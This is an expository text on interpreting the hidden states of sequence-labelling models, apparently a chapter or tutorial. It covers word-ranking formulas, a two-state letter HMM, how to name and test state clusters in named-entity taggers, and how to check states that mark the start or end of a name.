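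Knowles (2012), in *Vowel Harmony*, weighs the same choice for statistical models of languages such as Finnish, where the vowels within a word tend to agree in features such as tongue position. Occurrence counts are closer to the language speakers hear and supply more data, but they can give a few frequent words too much influence. In Bible translations, for example, frequent foreign names often don't follow the sound patterns of the language. Type counts avoid this but overweight words with many inflected forms, so a list of Spanish types would favour verbs over nouns. Knowles reports results for both kinds of count. Both the number of firings and the number of types are easy to report for hidden states too.

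Analysts should count types in the form the model receives. Thai and colleagues, in their 2018 experiments, replaced numbers with zeros before training. Their model therefore receives "911" and "310" as the same token, and listing them separately would make a state seem to cover more types than it does.

### Three rankings

Let $n_{jw}$ be the number of times state $j$ fires on word $w$, $n_j$ the state's total number of firings, $n_w$ the number of occurrences of the word, and $N$ the length of the text. With state posteriors, the counts become sums of probabilities. Three rankings are in common use:

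$$P(w \mid j) = \frac{n_{jw}}{n_j} \qquad P(j \mid w) = \frac{n_{jw}}{n_w} \qquad \frac{P(w \mid j)}{P(w)} = \frac{n_{jw}\,N}{n_j\, n_w}$$

$P(w \mid j)$, the probability of the token given the state, shows which words make up most of the state's firings, but it favours words that are common everywhere. $P(j \mid w)$, the probability of the state given the token, measures how reliably the state fires on a word, so a rare word can rank first if the state fires on it every time. The ratio $P(w \mid j)/P(w)$ measures how many times more common the word is within the state than in the text as a whole.

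$P(j \mid w)$ and the ratio always rank the words of a single state in the same order, because the ratio equals $P(j \mid w)$ divided by $P(j)$, the state's share of the text, which is the same for every word. They can rank states differently, however. If a state fires on half the occurrences of a word, the ratio is 1 when the state covers half the text, which is no more than chance, and 256 when it covers one token in 512. The ratio is therefore better for finding the state most specific to a given word, and $P(j \mid w)$ is better for predicting which state will fire on it.

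### Two states for English letters

A small HMM shows how much the ranking matters. Stamp trained it on the first 50,000 characters of the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English texts, after removing punctuation and numbers and converting capitals to lower case, which left only the 26 letters and the space. The model had two states, started from near-uniform random values, and was not told which letters are vowels. Stamp traces the experiment to R. L. Cave and L. P. Neuwirth, who published it in 1980 and could interpret models with up to twelve states.

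Over 100 rounds of training, the log-probability of the text rose from −165,097 to −137,305. Per character, that is an improvement from a typical probability of about 1 in 27, no better than guessing among the symbols, to about 1 in 16. One state came to produce mainly vowels and the other mainly consonants. The first two columns of figures below are part of Stamp's final emission table, and the other three follow from the model's probabilities:

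| Symbol | Probability in vowel state | Probability in consonant state | Share of text | Probability of vowel state given symbol | Ratio for vowel state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| space | 0.332 | 0.013 | 0.169 | 0.96 | 1.96 |
| e | 0.214 | 0.000 | 0.105 | 1.00 | 2.04 |
| a | 0.138 | 0.001 | 0.068 | 0.99 | 2.03 |
| o | 0.132 | 0.000 | 0.065 | 1.00 | 2.04 |
| i | 0.123 | 0.000 | 0.060 | 1.00 | 2.04 |
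| u | 0.045 | 0.000 | 0.022 | 1.00 | 2.04 |
| t | 0.011 | 0.144 | 0.079 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| k | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| y | 0.000 | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

To obtain the last three columns, one first needs each state's share of the text. The vowel state follows itself with probability 0.256 and follows the consonant state with probability 0.716. Its long-run share $p$ must therefore satisfy

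$$p = 0.256\,p + 0.716\,(1 - p)$$

which gives 0.49, leaving 0.51 for the consonant state. The space then makes up 0.49 × 0.332 + 0.51 × 0.013, or 0.169, of all characters. The vowel state accounts for 0.163 of that, so the probability of the vowel state given a space is 0.96.

The space is the most common symbol in the "vowel state", well ahead of "e". Ranking symbols by the probability of the state given the symbol instead puts the space sixth, behind all five vowels. Four of the vowels tie at 1.00, including "e" and "u", although "u" is less than a quarter as common as "e".

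The consonant state's ranking changes even more. Its most common letter is "t", with a probability of 0.144. But the vowel state also produces "t" occasionally, while its probabilities for thirteen other consonants are zero to the five decimal places that Stamp gives. Those thirteen move to the top of the second ranking, including "z", which occurs only about 28 times in the whole text. "T" falls from first place to twentieth, ahead of only "k" among the consonants.

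Chandak and colleagues use the same table to compare symbols, treating each symbol's two probabilities as a vector. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction. It is 0.9999 for "a" and "e", 0.999 for the space and "e", and only 0.08 for "a" and "t", so on this measure, too, the space belongs with the vowels.

The transition probabilities suggest why the vowel state also includes the space. The model leaves the vowel state with probability 0.74 and the consonant state with probability 0.72, so the two states mostly alternate. Knowles notes that two-state HMMs typically alternate this way when they separate vowels from consonants, whereas a model trained only on the vowels of a language with vowel harmony tends to stay in one state. Many English words begin and end with consonants, so a space, like a vowel, often has consonants on both sides. The state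 groups symbols by their place in the sequence, so the label "vowel" describes only some of them.

This may also explain why "y" belongs almost entirely to the consonant state even though it often spells a vowel sound. In "they", it stands between "e" and a space. If both neighbours are in the vowel state, the transitions favour the consonant state for "y" by 0.533 to 0.066. In "city", it stands between "t" and a space, and the transitions are nearly neutral, at 0.203 to 0.183. The transitions favour the vowel state only when "y" stands between two consonants, as in "system", by about 6.6 to 1. Even there the consonant state is more probable, because its emission probability for "y" is 136 times as high. Someone who named the states from the letters' sounds would count this as an error, but the model's only input was the order of the letters.

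Researchers often remove very common words such as "the" and "of" before ranking. Removing very common symbols here would have hidden the problem. Without the space, the vowel state's list begins with "e" at 0.320, "a" at 0.207 and "o" at 0.197, and looks like a clean list of vowels. For names, the same filter could remove particles such as "de", or the "the" inside an organisation's name.

Stamp's emission table is a list of the first kind. Each training round sets its entries to $n_{jw}/n_j$, using posterior counts from the training text. Researchers can apply the same formula to a CRF once, after training, but the resulting list describes the model's behaviour on that text and is not part of the model.

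### Rare words and minimum counts

Research on topic models gives some evidence about which ranking helps people most. A topic model sorts the words of a document collection into numbered topics according to which words occur in the same documents, and readers interpret each topic from a list of its words. Sievert and Shirley (2014), in *LDAvis*, combine the first and third rankings into a single score:

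$$r(w, j) = \lambda \log P(w \mid j) + (1 - \lambda) \log \frac{P(w \mid j)}{P(w)}$$

Words rank by probability alone when $\lambda = 1$ and by the ratio alone when $\lambda = 0$. For a topic that came mostly from a motorcycle discussion group, ranking by probability put "out", "up" and placeholders for numbers and email addresses at the top. With $\lambda = 1/3$, the top words were "oil", "plastic", "pipes", "fluid" and "lights". Sievert and Shirley asked 29 colleagues to match each five-word list to one of three discussion groups. For topics of medium difficulty, the estimated share of correct answers peaked at 70% with $\lambda$ at about 0.6, compared with 53% near 0 and 63% near 1.

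A larger comparison had a similar result. Alokaili, Aletras and Stevenson, in *Re-Ranking Words to Improve Interpretability of Automatically Generated Topics*, showed people a newspaper article and six word lists, and asked which list fitted the article. The relative ranking divided a word's probability in the topic by the sum of its probabilities in all topics. That equals the probability of the topic given the word if all topics are equally common. Two further rankings multiplied the word's probability by a measure of how specific it was, either to the topic or to a small number of documents. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

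| Words shown | Probability alone | Relative ranking | Combined, by topic | Combined, by document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 55 | 70 | 73 |
| 10 | 67 | 48 | 76 | 70 |
| 20 | 69 | 64 | 74 | 72 |

In a topic about films, the relative ranking replaced "film" and "movie" with names such as "tomei", "laughlin" and "beatty". Alokaili and colleagues had already removed every word that occurred in fewer than five documents, but rare names still reached the top.

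Both studies measured how well people could match a list to a topic when the correct answer was known. Hidden states have no known correct answer, and a list can be easy to interpret but misleading, as the vowel list without the space would be. It therefore seems safer to print the first two rankings side by side than to merge them. In the letter model, merging would make little difference. The ratio cannot exceed one divided by the state's share of the text. That limit is 2.04 here, and the space stays ahead of "e" unless $\lambda$ is below about 0.08. With 512 equally common states, the limit is 512, so rare words can rise much further.

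A minimum count limits this effect. On the best path, a word that occurs once has a $P(j \mid w)$ of 0 or 1, so every such word goes to the top of some state's list. Five firings out of five are better evidence, but not strong, because a state that fires on only 55% of a word's occurrences would produce five out of five about 5% of the time if the occurrences were independent. In news text they often aren't, because one story may repeat a name many times, so it makes sense to count documents too, as Alokaili and colleagues did.

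A state also needs to fire a minimum number of times before it can be interpreted. If it fires only three times on the held-out text, almost any three words will suggest some description. It is better to list such a state as too rare to interpret than to omit it, so that readers can see what share of the states the interpretations cover.

### Printing contexts and a random sample

The final list should show each word with a few words on either side, the tagger's label and, where available, the correct label. A list with only the word "the" would not show that the 2017 tagger's special state for that word helped it label a long organisation name as a single entity. Context matters even more for the 2018 model, because its encoder also takes the surrounding text as input.

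The top-ranked tokens can also be unrepresentative of the rest. In the letter model, the five most common symbols make up 94% of the vowel state but only 54% of the consonant state. States that fire on words can have much longer tails of less common tokens, especially if they fire on names.

A uniform random sample of all the state's firings, whatever their rank or posterior, corrects for this. If one firing in ten is of a kind missing from the top of the list, a sample of thirty will include at least one such firing about 96% of the time.

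## Naming a token cluster: surnames, name particles and other roles

Once a researcher has a state's ranked words and a sample of its firings, the state still needs a name, and any name covers more tokens than the list does. If a state is called "surnames", readers will expect it to fire on surnames that aren't in the list, and not on first names. Thai and colleagues printed word lists for six states of their 2017 tagger:

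| State | Tokens | Apparent name |
|---|---|---|
| 192 | Van, Dal, De, Manne, Jan, Den, Della, Der | name particles |
| 204 | Hendrix, Lien, Werner, Peter, Sylvie, Jack | first names |
| 228 | Miller, Cesar, Jensen, Dickson, Abbott | surnames |
| 283 | British, German, Polish, Australian | nationalities |
| 297 | 911, 310, 150, 11 | numbers |
| 269 | Korean-related, Beijing-funded, Richmond-based | place names with a hyphenated ending |

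Thai and colleagues name only states 192 and 228. Most readers would probably choose the other four names after seeing the words.

### Words that do not fit

At least two of the six "first names" in state 204 are surnames. In the opening stories of a copy of the CoNLL-2003 data on Hugging Face, "Hendrix" is the guitarist Jimi Hendrix, and "Lien" is Lien Chan, then vice-president of Taiwan, whose family name comes first, as is usual in Chinese. "Hendrix" occurs once after "Jimi" and four times alone, and "Lien" occurs once before "Chan" and once alone, so the word is the first token of a person's name in six of the seven cases. "Werner" and "Peter" also come first in these stories, in "Werner Zwingmann" and "Peter Blackburn". "First token of a person name" may therefore be a better name for state 204.

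Position could also explain why "Cesar" appears among the surnames. It is a first name for many people, but it comes last in a name such as "Julio Cesar", so state 228 might fire on the last token of a longer name rather than on surnames. The two descriptions differ for a large share of the data, because news stories tend to give a full name once and then the surname alone. The first story in the Hugging Face copy has "Franz Fischler" once and "Fischler" alone four times. A state for surnames could fire on all five occurrences of "Fischler", but a state for the last token of a longer name could fire only on the one in "Franz Fischler".

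Six of the eight words in state 192 are particles. The other two are "Jan", a common first name in several European languages, and "Manne", which is not an obvious particle in any of them. Both could stand directly before a surname, which would fit the report that this state almost always leads to a surname state. All eight words are capitalized, but the particles in "Nikolaus van der Pas" and "Loyola de Palacio" in the opening stories are lowercase. The list doesn't show whether the state also fires on "van" and "de", or what happens in "van der Pas", where the first particle is followed by another particle rather than a surname.

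Some misfits may come from annotation errors rather than the model. In the opening stories, annotators labelled the bank Toronto Dominion as a person and, in one sentence, a foreign ministry spokesman named Shen as an organisation. A tagger trained on such labels could assign "Dominion" to a person state, and someone reading only the words would not know why.

The opening stories are dated 22 August 1996. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder took the test stories from December, so the opening stories belong to the text available for building taggers. "Hendrix" and "Lien" together suggest that Thai and colleagues drew their lists at least partly from that text. One of the same stories contains the phrase "Association for Relations Across the Taiwan Straits", which they give as an example of the hidden states' success. The phrase may also occur in the December stories. If it doesn't, the tagger had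 the correct labels for it during training, and the example is much weaker evidence.

### What the state numbers add

The numbers of the states give information that the words don't. States above 256 can exist only in the 2017 model with 512 states. If its states form equal blocks of 64, numbered from zero, the three states for parts of person names share one block, and the other states that Thai and colleagues mention fall into two more:

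| Range | States in the word table | Other states mentioned | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192–255 | 192, 204, 228 | – | I-PER |
| 256–319 | 269, 283, 297 | 257, 272 | I-MISC |
| 384–447 | – | 392, 445 | I-ORG |

The paper doesn't give this arrangement, so I inferred it from the numbering, but it has some independent support. Thai and colleagues describe states 257 and 272 as marking the start and end of miscellaneous names, and 392 and 445 as doing the same for organisations. All four fall in the expected ranges. States 192, 272 and 392 fire on persons, miscellaneous names and organisations respectively, which is evidence against the alternative that the numbers rotate through the labels, with states 0, 8, 16 and so on sharing one. Under that arrangement, all three would have the same label because they are multiples of eight.

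If the arrangement is right, "numbers" is the wrong name for state 297, because the state can fire only on tokens that the tagger labels I-MISC. Most numbers in news text have the label O, such as the "10" in "10 percent" and the count of 47,600 sheep that Germany imported from Britain, both from the opening stories. State 297 would fire on numbers inside miscellaneous names, such as the "1000 Lakes Rally" or the "1993 World Cup", which *CoNLL#* (2024) mentions in its analysis of more recent taggers' errors on the same data. It might also fire on numbers in product names, since 911 is also a Porsche and 310 an Airbus.

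This changes the account of how the state works, because the 2017 encoder receives one token at a time and so gives "150" the same token scores in "150 people" as inside a name. Only the transitions from neighbouring states can move it into state 297, and the word list omits those neighbours. Deciding whether a number belongs to a name isn't easy even for taggers with more context. All three models examined in *CoNLL#* found "World Cup" but left "1993" outside the name.

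"Nationalities" is also too broad a name for state 283, which at most covers nationality words that are names in their own right or parts of miscellaneous names. The opening stories mention the "Welsh National Farmers' Union", and every word of that phrase is part of an organisation's name. If the tagger labels it correctly, "Welsh" goes to a state in the I-ORG block and state 283 cannot fire on it. The list for state 269 contains "Beijing-funded" but not ordinary hyphenated words because of the block that state belongs to. The annotators labelled "EU-wide" as a miscellaneous name, but "brain-wasting" and "six-year" as O.

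### Six states out of 512

The table covers about 1% of the states, and Thai and colleagues don't explain how they chose which to include. The only state they describe outside the three blocks above is an unnumbered one for "the". This leaves out locations, which are the most common type of name in the training set, and tokens outside any name, which are the great majority of tokens.

Many of the remaining states may rarely be used. Three of the eight labels are B- labels, which occur only where two names of the same type are next to each other. With equal blocks, 192 of the 512 states (37.5%) are reserved for these rare tokens. A complete table might therefore have many empty or nearly empty rows.

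Choosing which states to show can also make a division look clearer than it is. Suppose that half of all tokens in person names are surnames, and that the 64 states of the I-PER block share these tokens out at random. The chance that five words from one state are all surnames is then

$$0.5^5 = \frac{1}{32}$$

so about two of the 64 states would have a perfect list of five surnames, although none of them had specialised. The same holds for state 283. If half of the tokens in miscellaneous names are nationality words, about four states in the block would show four of them by chance.

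The list of particles is much harder to explain in this way. Suppose that 3% of the tokens in person names are particles. The chance that at least six out of eight random words are particles is then about 1 in 50 million, and the chance of finding such a state among 64 is about 1 in 800,000. Any realistic share gives a tiny probability. State 192 is therefore good evidence that training separated particles from other parts of names, unless someone picked the eight words by hand from a much longer list. The five words for state 228 are weaker evidence, even though "surnames" sounds like the more natural category.

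### A complete set of proper nouns

Petrov and colleagues avoided part of this problem when they examined their split grammars. They took one grammar at random from those they had trained and, for each part of speech they chose to print, gave the three most frequent words of every subcategory. Proper nouns had sixteen subcategories at that stage. The names in the last column are suggestions based on the words and on the short description that Petrov and colleagues give:

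| Number | Most frequent words | Possible name |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Jr., Goldman, INC. | unclear |
| 1 | Bush, Noriega, Peters | surnames |
| 2 | J., E., L. | initials |
| 3 | York, Francisco, Street | second words of place names |
| 4 | Inc, Exchange, Co | company endings without a full stop |
| 5 | Inc., Corp., Co. | company endings |
| 6 | Stock, Exchange, York | unclear, perhaps parts of "New York Stock Exchange" |
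| 7 | Corp., Inc., Group | company endings |
| 8 | Congress, Japan, IBM | unclear, perhaps names of one word |
| 9 | Friday, September, August | days and months |
| 10 | Shearson, D., Ford | unclear |
| 11 | U.S., Treasury, Senate | the United States and its institutions |
| 12 | John, Robert, James | first names |
| 13 | Mr., Ms., President | titles |
| 14 | Oct., Nov., Sept. | abbreviated months |
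| 15 | New, San, Wall | first words of place names |

The subcategories include both surnames and first names. Since they come from a different kind of model trained on a different newspaper, this makes it more plausible that the 2017 tagger found a similar division. But four of the sixteen subcategories have no clear name, and the corresponding share for the tagger can't be calculated from six chosen states.

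Subcategories 3 and 15 also show that a division may follow position more than meaning. "New York" (a state or city), "San Francisco" (a city) and "Wall Street" (a street) name different kinds of places, but the grammar groups their first words together and their second words together. States 204 and 228 have the same kind of ambiguity.

Company endings fall into three subcategories. Two of them share "Inc." and "Corp." among their top three words, so a researcher who names each one separately would probably give both the same name. Determiner subcategories 0 and 8 have the same list, "the", "The" and "a". Either these two subcategories have the same role, or they differ in a way that the most frequent words don't show.

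Grammatical context can sometimes settle such cases. Two subcategories of personal pronouns have "it" as their most frequent word, but one continues with "he" and "they" and the other with "them" and "him". Petrov and colleagues found that this division follows the pronoun's position in the sentence very closely. Since "it" has the same form as a subject and as an object, only its position shows which subcategory a particular "it" belongs to. Numbers in the same grammar have twelve subcategories, including one for years (1989, 1990, 1988) and one for "million", "billion" and "trillion", so "numbers" might be too broad a name even for a state that did fire on ordinary numbers.

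In their 2018 follow-up, Thai and colleagues plotted the vectors the model had learned for the nursing-record labels, but published no word lists. They pointed to two labels with little in common in meaning, the patient's sex and the general status of the nurse's shift. Annotators mark each of these labels only once per record, and a name based on words alone would miss this kind of similarity.

### Turning a name into predictions

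A researcher can test a name by using it to predict firings that played no part in writing it. This takes four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the state's firings, read them in context and write down a name.
2. Draw fresh tokens from other documents. Half should be tokens on which the state fires, and half should be other tokens from the same block.
3. Give someone the name and the tokens in context, without the states, and ask which tokens the name covers.
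4. Count the hits and the misses.

The comparison tokens must come from the same block. If they came from the whole text, anyone could separate a person state's tokens from the rest by picking out people's names, so "surnames", "first names" and "persons" would all score well. The one exception is a state name that may be wrong about the block itself, such as "numbers" for state 297, which must also be tested against tokens with other labels.

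Suppose that the name for state 228 is "surnames", and the fresh sample has 50 tokens on which the state fires and 50 other tokens from person names. The judge marks 45 of the first 50 as surnames, but also 30 of the other 50. The name is therefore right for the 45 marked tokens in the first group and the 20 unmarked tokens in the second, or 65 out of 100, when guessing would give about 50. The researcher uses these results to change the name to "surname after a first name", so testing the new name requires a new sample. In that sample, the judge marks 43 of the 50 tokens on which the state fires and 6 of the other 50, so the new name is right for 43 + 44 = 87 tokens.

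A high score doesn't mean that this is the only state for such surnames. If the state fires on one in 64 of the tokens in person names, it would fire on about 156 of 10,000 such tokens. At the rates above, the name would describe 134 of these, but also about 1,180 tokens on which the state does not fire. About nine out of ten of the tokens the name describes would therefore belong to other states.

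It helps to write down a rival name at the start and look for tokens on which the two names disagree. The opening stories of the CoNLL-2003 data supply one for each state in the table:

| State | Name | Rival name | Test token | Covered by name | Covered by rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | name particle | any token before a name's last word | "Lloyd" in "John Lloyd Jones" | no | yes |
| 204 | first name | first token of a person name | "Fischler" in "Fischler proposed" | no | yes |
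| 228 | surname | last token of a longer person name | "Fischler" in "Fischler proposed" | yes | no |
| 283 | nationality adjective | any word for a nationality | "Germans" in "Germans buying German cars" | no | yes |
| 297 | number | number in a miscellaneous name | "10" in "10 percent" | yes | no |
| 269 | place name with a hyphenated ending | any name with a hyphenated ending | "EU-wide" | no | yes |

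A firing on one of these tokens is stronger evidence than the lack of one. If state 204 fires on "Fischler", it is not only a state for first names. If it doesn't, another of the 64 states may have fired on that token instead, so the researcher needs many more examples before rejecting the rival name for the state.

### Asking people to find the intruder

Before naming a state, a researcher can check whether its words belong together. Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009) developed a test for this with topic models in *Reading Tea Leaves*. They took the five most probable words of a topic and added an intruder, a word improbable in that topic but probable in another. Eight people saw the six words in random order and chose the one that didn't belong. The score, called model precision, is the share of people who found the intruder. Guessing would give about 17%.

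For example, most people can pick out "apple" as the intruder in "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". One topic from the *New York Times* consisted of "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight people chose "taxis" as the intruder, although it was one of the topic's own words. A reader who saw only the five words might have called the topic "politics" and ignored the misfit, but in the test it leads to a low score.

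Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model, with 50, 100 or 150 topics each, on 8,447 newspaper articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. The correlated topic model usually predicted unseen documents best but did worst with human judges. Models that predicted better tended to have lower precision. Chang and colleagues suggest that finer-grained topics are less useful to people. Something similar could happen in a tagger. The rise in F1 from 8 to 512 states shows that the additional states help the tagger, but not that people can name them.

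The test needs changes to work for hidden states. Chang and colleagues removed all proper nouns from the texts because judges in early trials had needed too much general knowledge, and they asked judges to focus on meaning, not grammar or spelling. But proper nouns are most of the material for a name tagger, and a state may respond to position or spelling. The intruder should also come from the same block. If "Baghdad" were added to the words for state 228, judges would only have to tell a city from a person. "Peter" would be a better test, and some judges would probably choose "Cesar" as the intruder instead.

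Showing each word in its sentence would be better still. "Hendrix" looks like an intruder among "Werner, Peter, Sylvie, Jack", but may not when shown in "Hendrix penned", where it is the first token of a name, as the others are. Even then, the test measures only whether the words seem to belong together. The four numbers in state 297 would pass easily, but "numbers" would probably still be the wrong name for the state.

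### One state, several texts

Words can also fit together under a clear name only because of the text they come from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT is a language model that represents a sentence by 768 numbers. The researchers treated each number as one neuron's activation and looked for the sentences with the highest values.

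Neuron 221 seemed to mean something different in each of three collections of text. In questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated it most strongly were about the meaning of songs, such as one by Eric Clapton. In Wikipedia, they began with dates and described events, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In novels, they described someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who saw only one of these sets of sentences could have named the neuron with confidence.

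To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences from one of four collections. Some sets had the highest values for a neuron, some had the highest values for a random combination of all the neurons, and some were random sentences. Two annotators judged each set:

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
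| Neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random combination of neurons | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Annotators found far fewer patterns in random sentences than in those for neurons, so they were not just imagining the neuron patterns. But they found as many patterns for random combinations as for neurons, so a clear pattern is no evidence that a neuron is a special unit of meaning. On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Individual annotators ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per set.

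Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect partly to the collections. Each occupies its own region of BERT's space, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences furthest in any direction therefore tend to resemble one another, but they differ between collections. Some meanings did carry over. Within a single collection, the frequency of a common word rose or fell steadily as a neuron's value increased in about a quarter of neuron-word pairs. In 1.6% of pairs, the trend had the same direction in all four collections, far more than chance would produce.

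Hidden states in a tagger are less prone to one part of this problem because a state either fires on a token or doesn't, so a researcher can sample from all its firings instead of relying on a few extreme ones. But every name for the 2017 states is based on Reuters stories from a few weeks of 1996. Those stories include a lot of sport and finance, and a state that fires on numbers in the names of rallies might fire on something else in a medical text. The researcher should therefore include the type of text in the name, or compile the list again from a second type of text.

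*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) addresses the same objection for a set of neurons that each promote one particular next word. Its examples come from the Pile, a large text collection made up of smaller ones, and each neuron's top examples came from at least two of the smaller collections. Agreement across sources makes an accidental pattern less likely. The paper notes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest values in only one kind of text.

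The random combinations suggest a control that would be easy to run on a tagger. For each state, a researcher draws a random set of tokens of the same size from the same block and asks people to name both sets without telling them which is which. If people name the random sets just as easily, and those names predict new tokens just as well, the state's own name has little value.

Language models could make such controls practical for every state. One model would name each state from a sample of its firings, and a second, given only the name, would predict firings on fresh tokens. Testing 100 fresh tokens for each of 512 states would take 51,200 judgements, or twice as many with the random sets. The person or program that writes the names should not also choose the test tokens. A language model can already identify "Miller" and "Jensen" as surnames, so it could write a plausible name for state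 228 from the five published words alone. That name would need the same test on fresh tokens as one written by a person.

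## Finding states that mark where a phrase begins or ends

Thai and colleagues describe some states of the 2017 tagger by a position in a phrase instead of a list of words. They report that state 257 marks the start of a miscellaneous name and state 272 its end, and that states 392 and 445 do the same for organisations. They say the states for first names and surnames do this for people. States like these could help the tagger, because a name counts as correct only if both its ends are right. They are also easier to test than a state for surnames, because the annotated text shows whether a token is the first in its phrase. But Thai and colleagues give no counts, and their description of state 257 fits two different rules.

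### Two readings of state 257

According to the paper, state 257 fires every time "an I-MISC token is followed by an I-MISC token", which signals the start of a phrase. In a two-word name, only the first word meets this condition. In "1000 Lakes Rally", both "1000" and "Lakes" meet it, although only "1000" is the start. An invented headline shows where the readings differ, along with three ways of encoding the same names:

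| Token | Italian | wins | 1000 | Lakes | Rally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOB label | I-MISC | O | I-MISC | I-MISC | I-MISC |
| BIO label | B-MISC | O | B-MISC | I-MISC | I-MISC |
| IOBES label | S-MISC | O | B-MISC | I-MISC | E-MISC |
| State 257 fires before any I-MISC token | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| State 257 fires at the start of a name | unclear | no | yes | no | no |

Neither rule is likely to hold without exceptions, because the best path gives each token only one state. If state 257 fired on every token before another I-MISC token, and state 272 fired on the last token of every multi-word name, the other states in the block could fire only on one-word names. That would fit "British" and "Korean-related", which often stand alone, but not the numbers of state 297, which seldom form a name by themselves. If state 257 fired only on the first token, state 297 could fire on a number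 in the middle of a name, but not on the "1000" of "1000 Lakes Rally". "Every time" therefore probably means "usually", and it would be useful to know how often each rule holds.

A few phrases begin with a word that no state in the I-MISC block can label correctly. In "Australian Davis Cup", the second name begins with "Davis", whose correct label is B-MISC, so the tagger needs a state from another block.

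### What the labels leave out

The IOB labels of the CoNLL-2003 data rarely mark the start of a name and never its end, and BIO labels mark only the start. IOBES adds E- for the last token of a longer name and S- for a one-word name, which makes 17 labels for four types of name. *Neural Architectures for Named Entity Recognition* (2016), whose tagger used this encoding, explains that it narrows the options for the next word, because after a confident I- label that word must be inside the same name or at its end. A tagger trained on IOBES labels therefore gets from the annotators the boundary information that a model would otherwise have to learn in states 257 and 272.

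Papers use the names "IOB" and "BIO" for either of these encodings, so *DeformAr* (2025), a study of how researchers evaluate name taggers, calls the CoNLL-2003 encoding IOB1 and the BIO encoding IOB2. It reports that ANERcorp, an Arabic data set described as IOB, follows IOB2. *DeformAr* also makes a mistake in its example. In "Barack Obama and Michelle Obama", it gives "Michelle" the label B-PER under IOB1, but the rule that Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder state for CoNLL-2003 requires I-PER because the word "and" separates the two names.

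Before concluding that a state marks the starts of names, a researcher should count the B- labels in the training file. For the 2017 tagger, the list of labels is enough to identify the encoding. Thai and colleagues left out B-PER as unnecessary, but it would be very common under BIO or IOBES, so they must have trained on the original encoding.

Training can have a reason to recover the missing distinction. Suppose organisations have a single state, and set the token scores aside. Each additional word then multiplies the weight of a name by the same factor $r$, so names of one, two and three words have weights in the proportion

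$$1 : r : r^2$$

No value of $r$ makes a two-word name more probable than both a one-word name and a three-word name. A chain with separate start and end states can favour names of exactly two words if moving from start to end has a high score and staying in either state has a low score.

Taggers with stronger encoders also benefit slightly from labels that mark boundaries. *Optimal Hyperparameters for Deep LSTM-Networks for Sequence Labeling Tasks* (2017) compared the three encodings on randomly chosen configurations of a recurrent tagger. Of 98 configurations for named-entity recognition, IOBES was best in 52.0%, BIO in 40.8% and IOB in 7.1%. IOB scored 0.46 F1 points lower than IOBES. On a second data set for finding entities, IOB was not the best in any of 106 configurations.

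Other results are less clear. *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (2011) reported no agreement on the best encoding and chose IOBES because it was the most expressive. *Neural Architectures for Named Entity Recognition* reported no significant gain from IOBES over an encoding that marks every start. Thai and colleagues tried both IOB and IOBES in 2018 and said IOB scored higher, but they published no figures. The hidden states may already have supplied the boundaries, or the larger set of labels may have left too few states for each label.

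### Precision and recall for a boundary state

A direct way to test a boundary state is to treat it as a detector. Precision is the share of its firings that fall on the boundary, and recall is the share of boundaries on which it fires.

Take an invented text with 200 organisation names of two or more words, 500 tokens in all. Within these names, state 392 fires 180 times, and 150 of those firings are on first tokens:

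$$\text{precision} = \frac{150}{180} = 0.83 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{150}{200} = 0.75$$

A state that fired at random on these 500 tokens would have a precision of 200/500, or 0.40. As in the test of a state's name, the comparison must use only the block's own names. A baseline computed over a whole text of 10,000 tokens would be a meaningless 0.02.

The baseline of 0.40 is slightly too low if the state never fires twice in one name. Suppose 120 of the names have two words, 60 have three and 20 have four. A state that fired on one random token in each name would hit the first token with probability 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, depending on the name's length, which averages 0.425 over the 200 names. The difference is small here but would be larger if most of the state's firings were in short names.

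Precision and recall for first tokens don't yet separate the two readings of the 2017 claim. For that, one has to split the firings by position:

| Position in the name | Tokens | Firings | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| Middle | 100 | 27 | 27% |
| Last | 200 | 3 | 1.5% |

Under the rule "any token before another token of the same name", the state's precision would rise to 177/180, or 0.98, but its recall would fall to 177/300, or 0.59. A state that followed this rule would also fire about as often on middle tokens as on first ones. This state fires almost three times as often on first tokens, so "start of a longer name" is the better description, although 27 exceptions still need explaining.

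A state can be scored against the names that the tagger predicts or the names that annotators marked. The first score shows what the state does inside the model, and the second shows whether it finds real boundaries. For example, if the tagger wrongly includes the word before an organisation's name as part of the name, state 392 may fire on that word, which would match the predicted boundary but not the annotated one. It helps to report both scores.

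### Other explanations for a high score

One-word names need a separate count, because their only token is both first and last. If state 392 also fires on most one-word organisations, it resembles the B- label of BIO. If it fires on almost none of them, it resembles the B- label of IOBES, and some other state probably marks one-word names, as S- does. The same count for state 445 would show whether it marks the end of every name or only of longer ones.

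A state may also respond to particular words that tend to occur at a boundary. The subcategories for company endings that Petrov and colleagues found would often detect the last word in an organisation's name, but might miss the end of "Bank of England". A state for surnames would likewise detect the ends of many people's names without responding to position.

Because the 2017 encoder takes one token at a time as input, a researcher can test whether a state responds to a word or to its position in a phrase. If state 392 fires on "Bank" in "Bank of England" but not in "Deutsche Bank", the word itself can't explain the difference. To test this more widely, a researcher can collect every word that occurs both at the start and at the end of organisation names and compare the state's firing rates in the two positions. This doesn't work for the 2018 tagger, because its token scores depend on the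 surrounding text.

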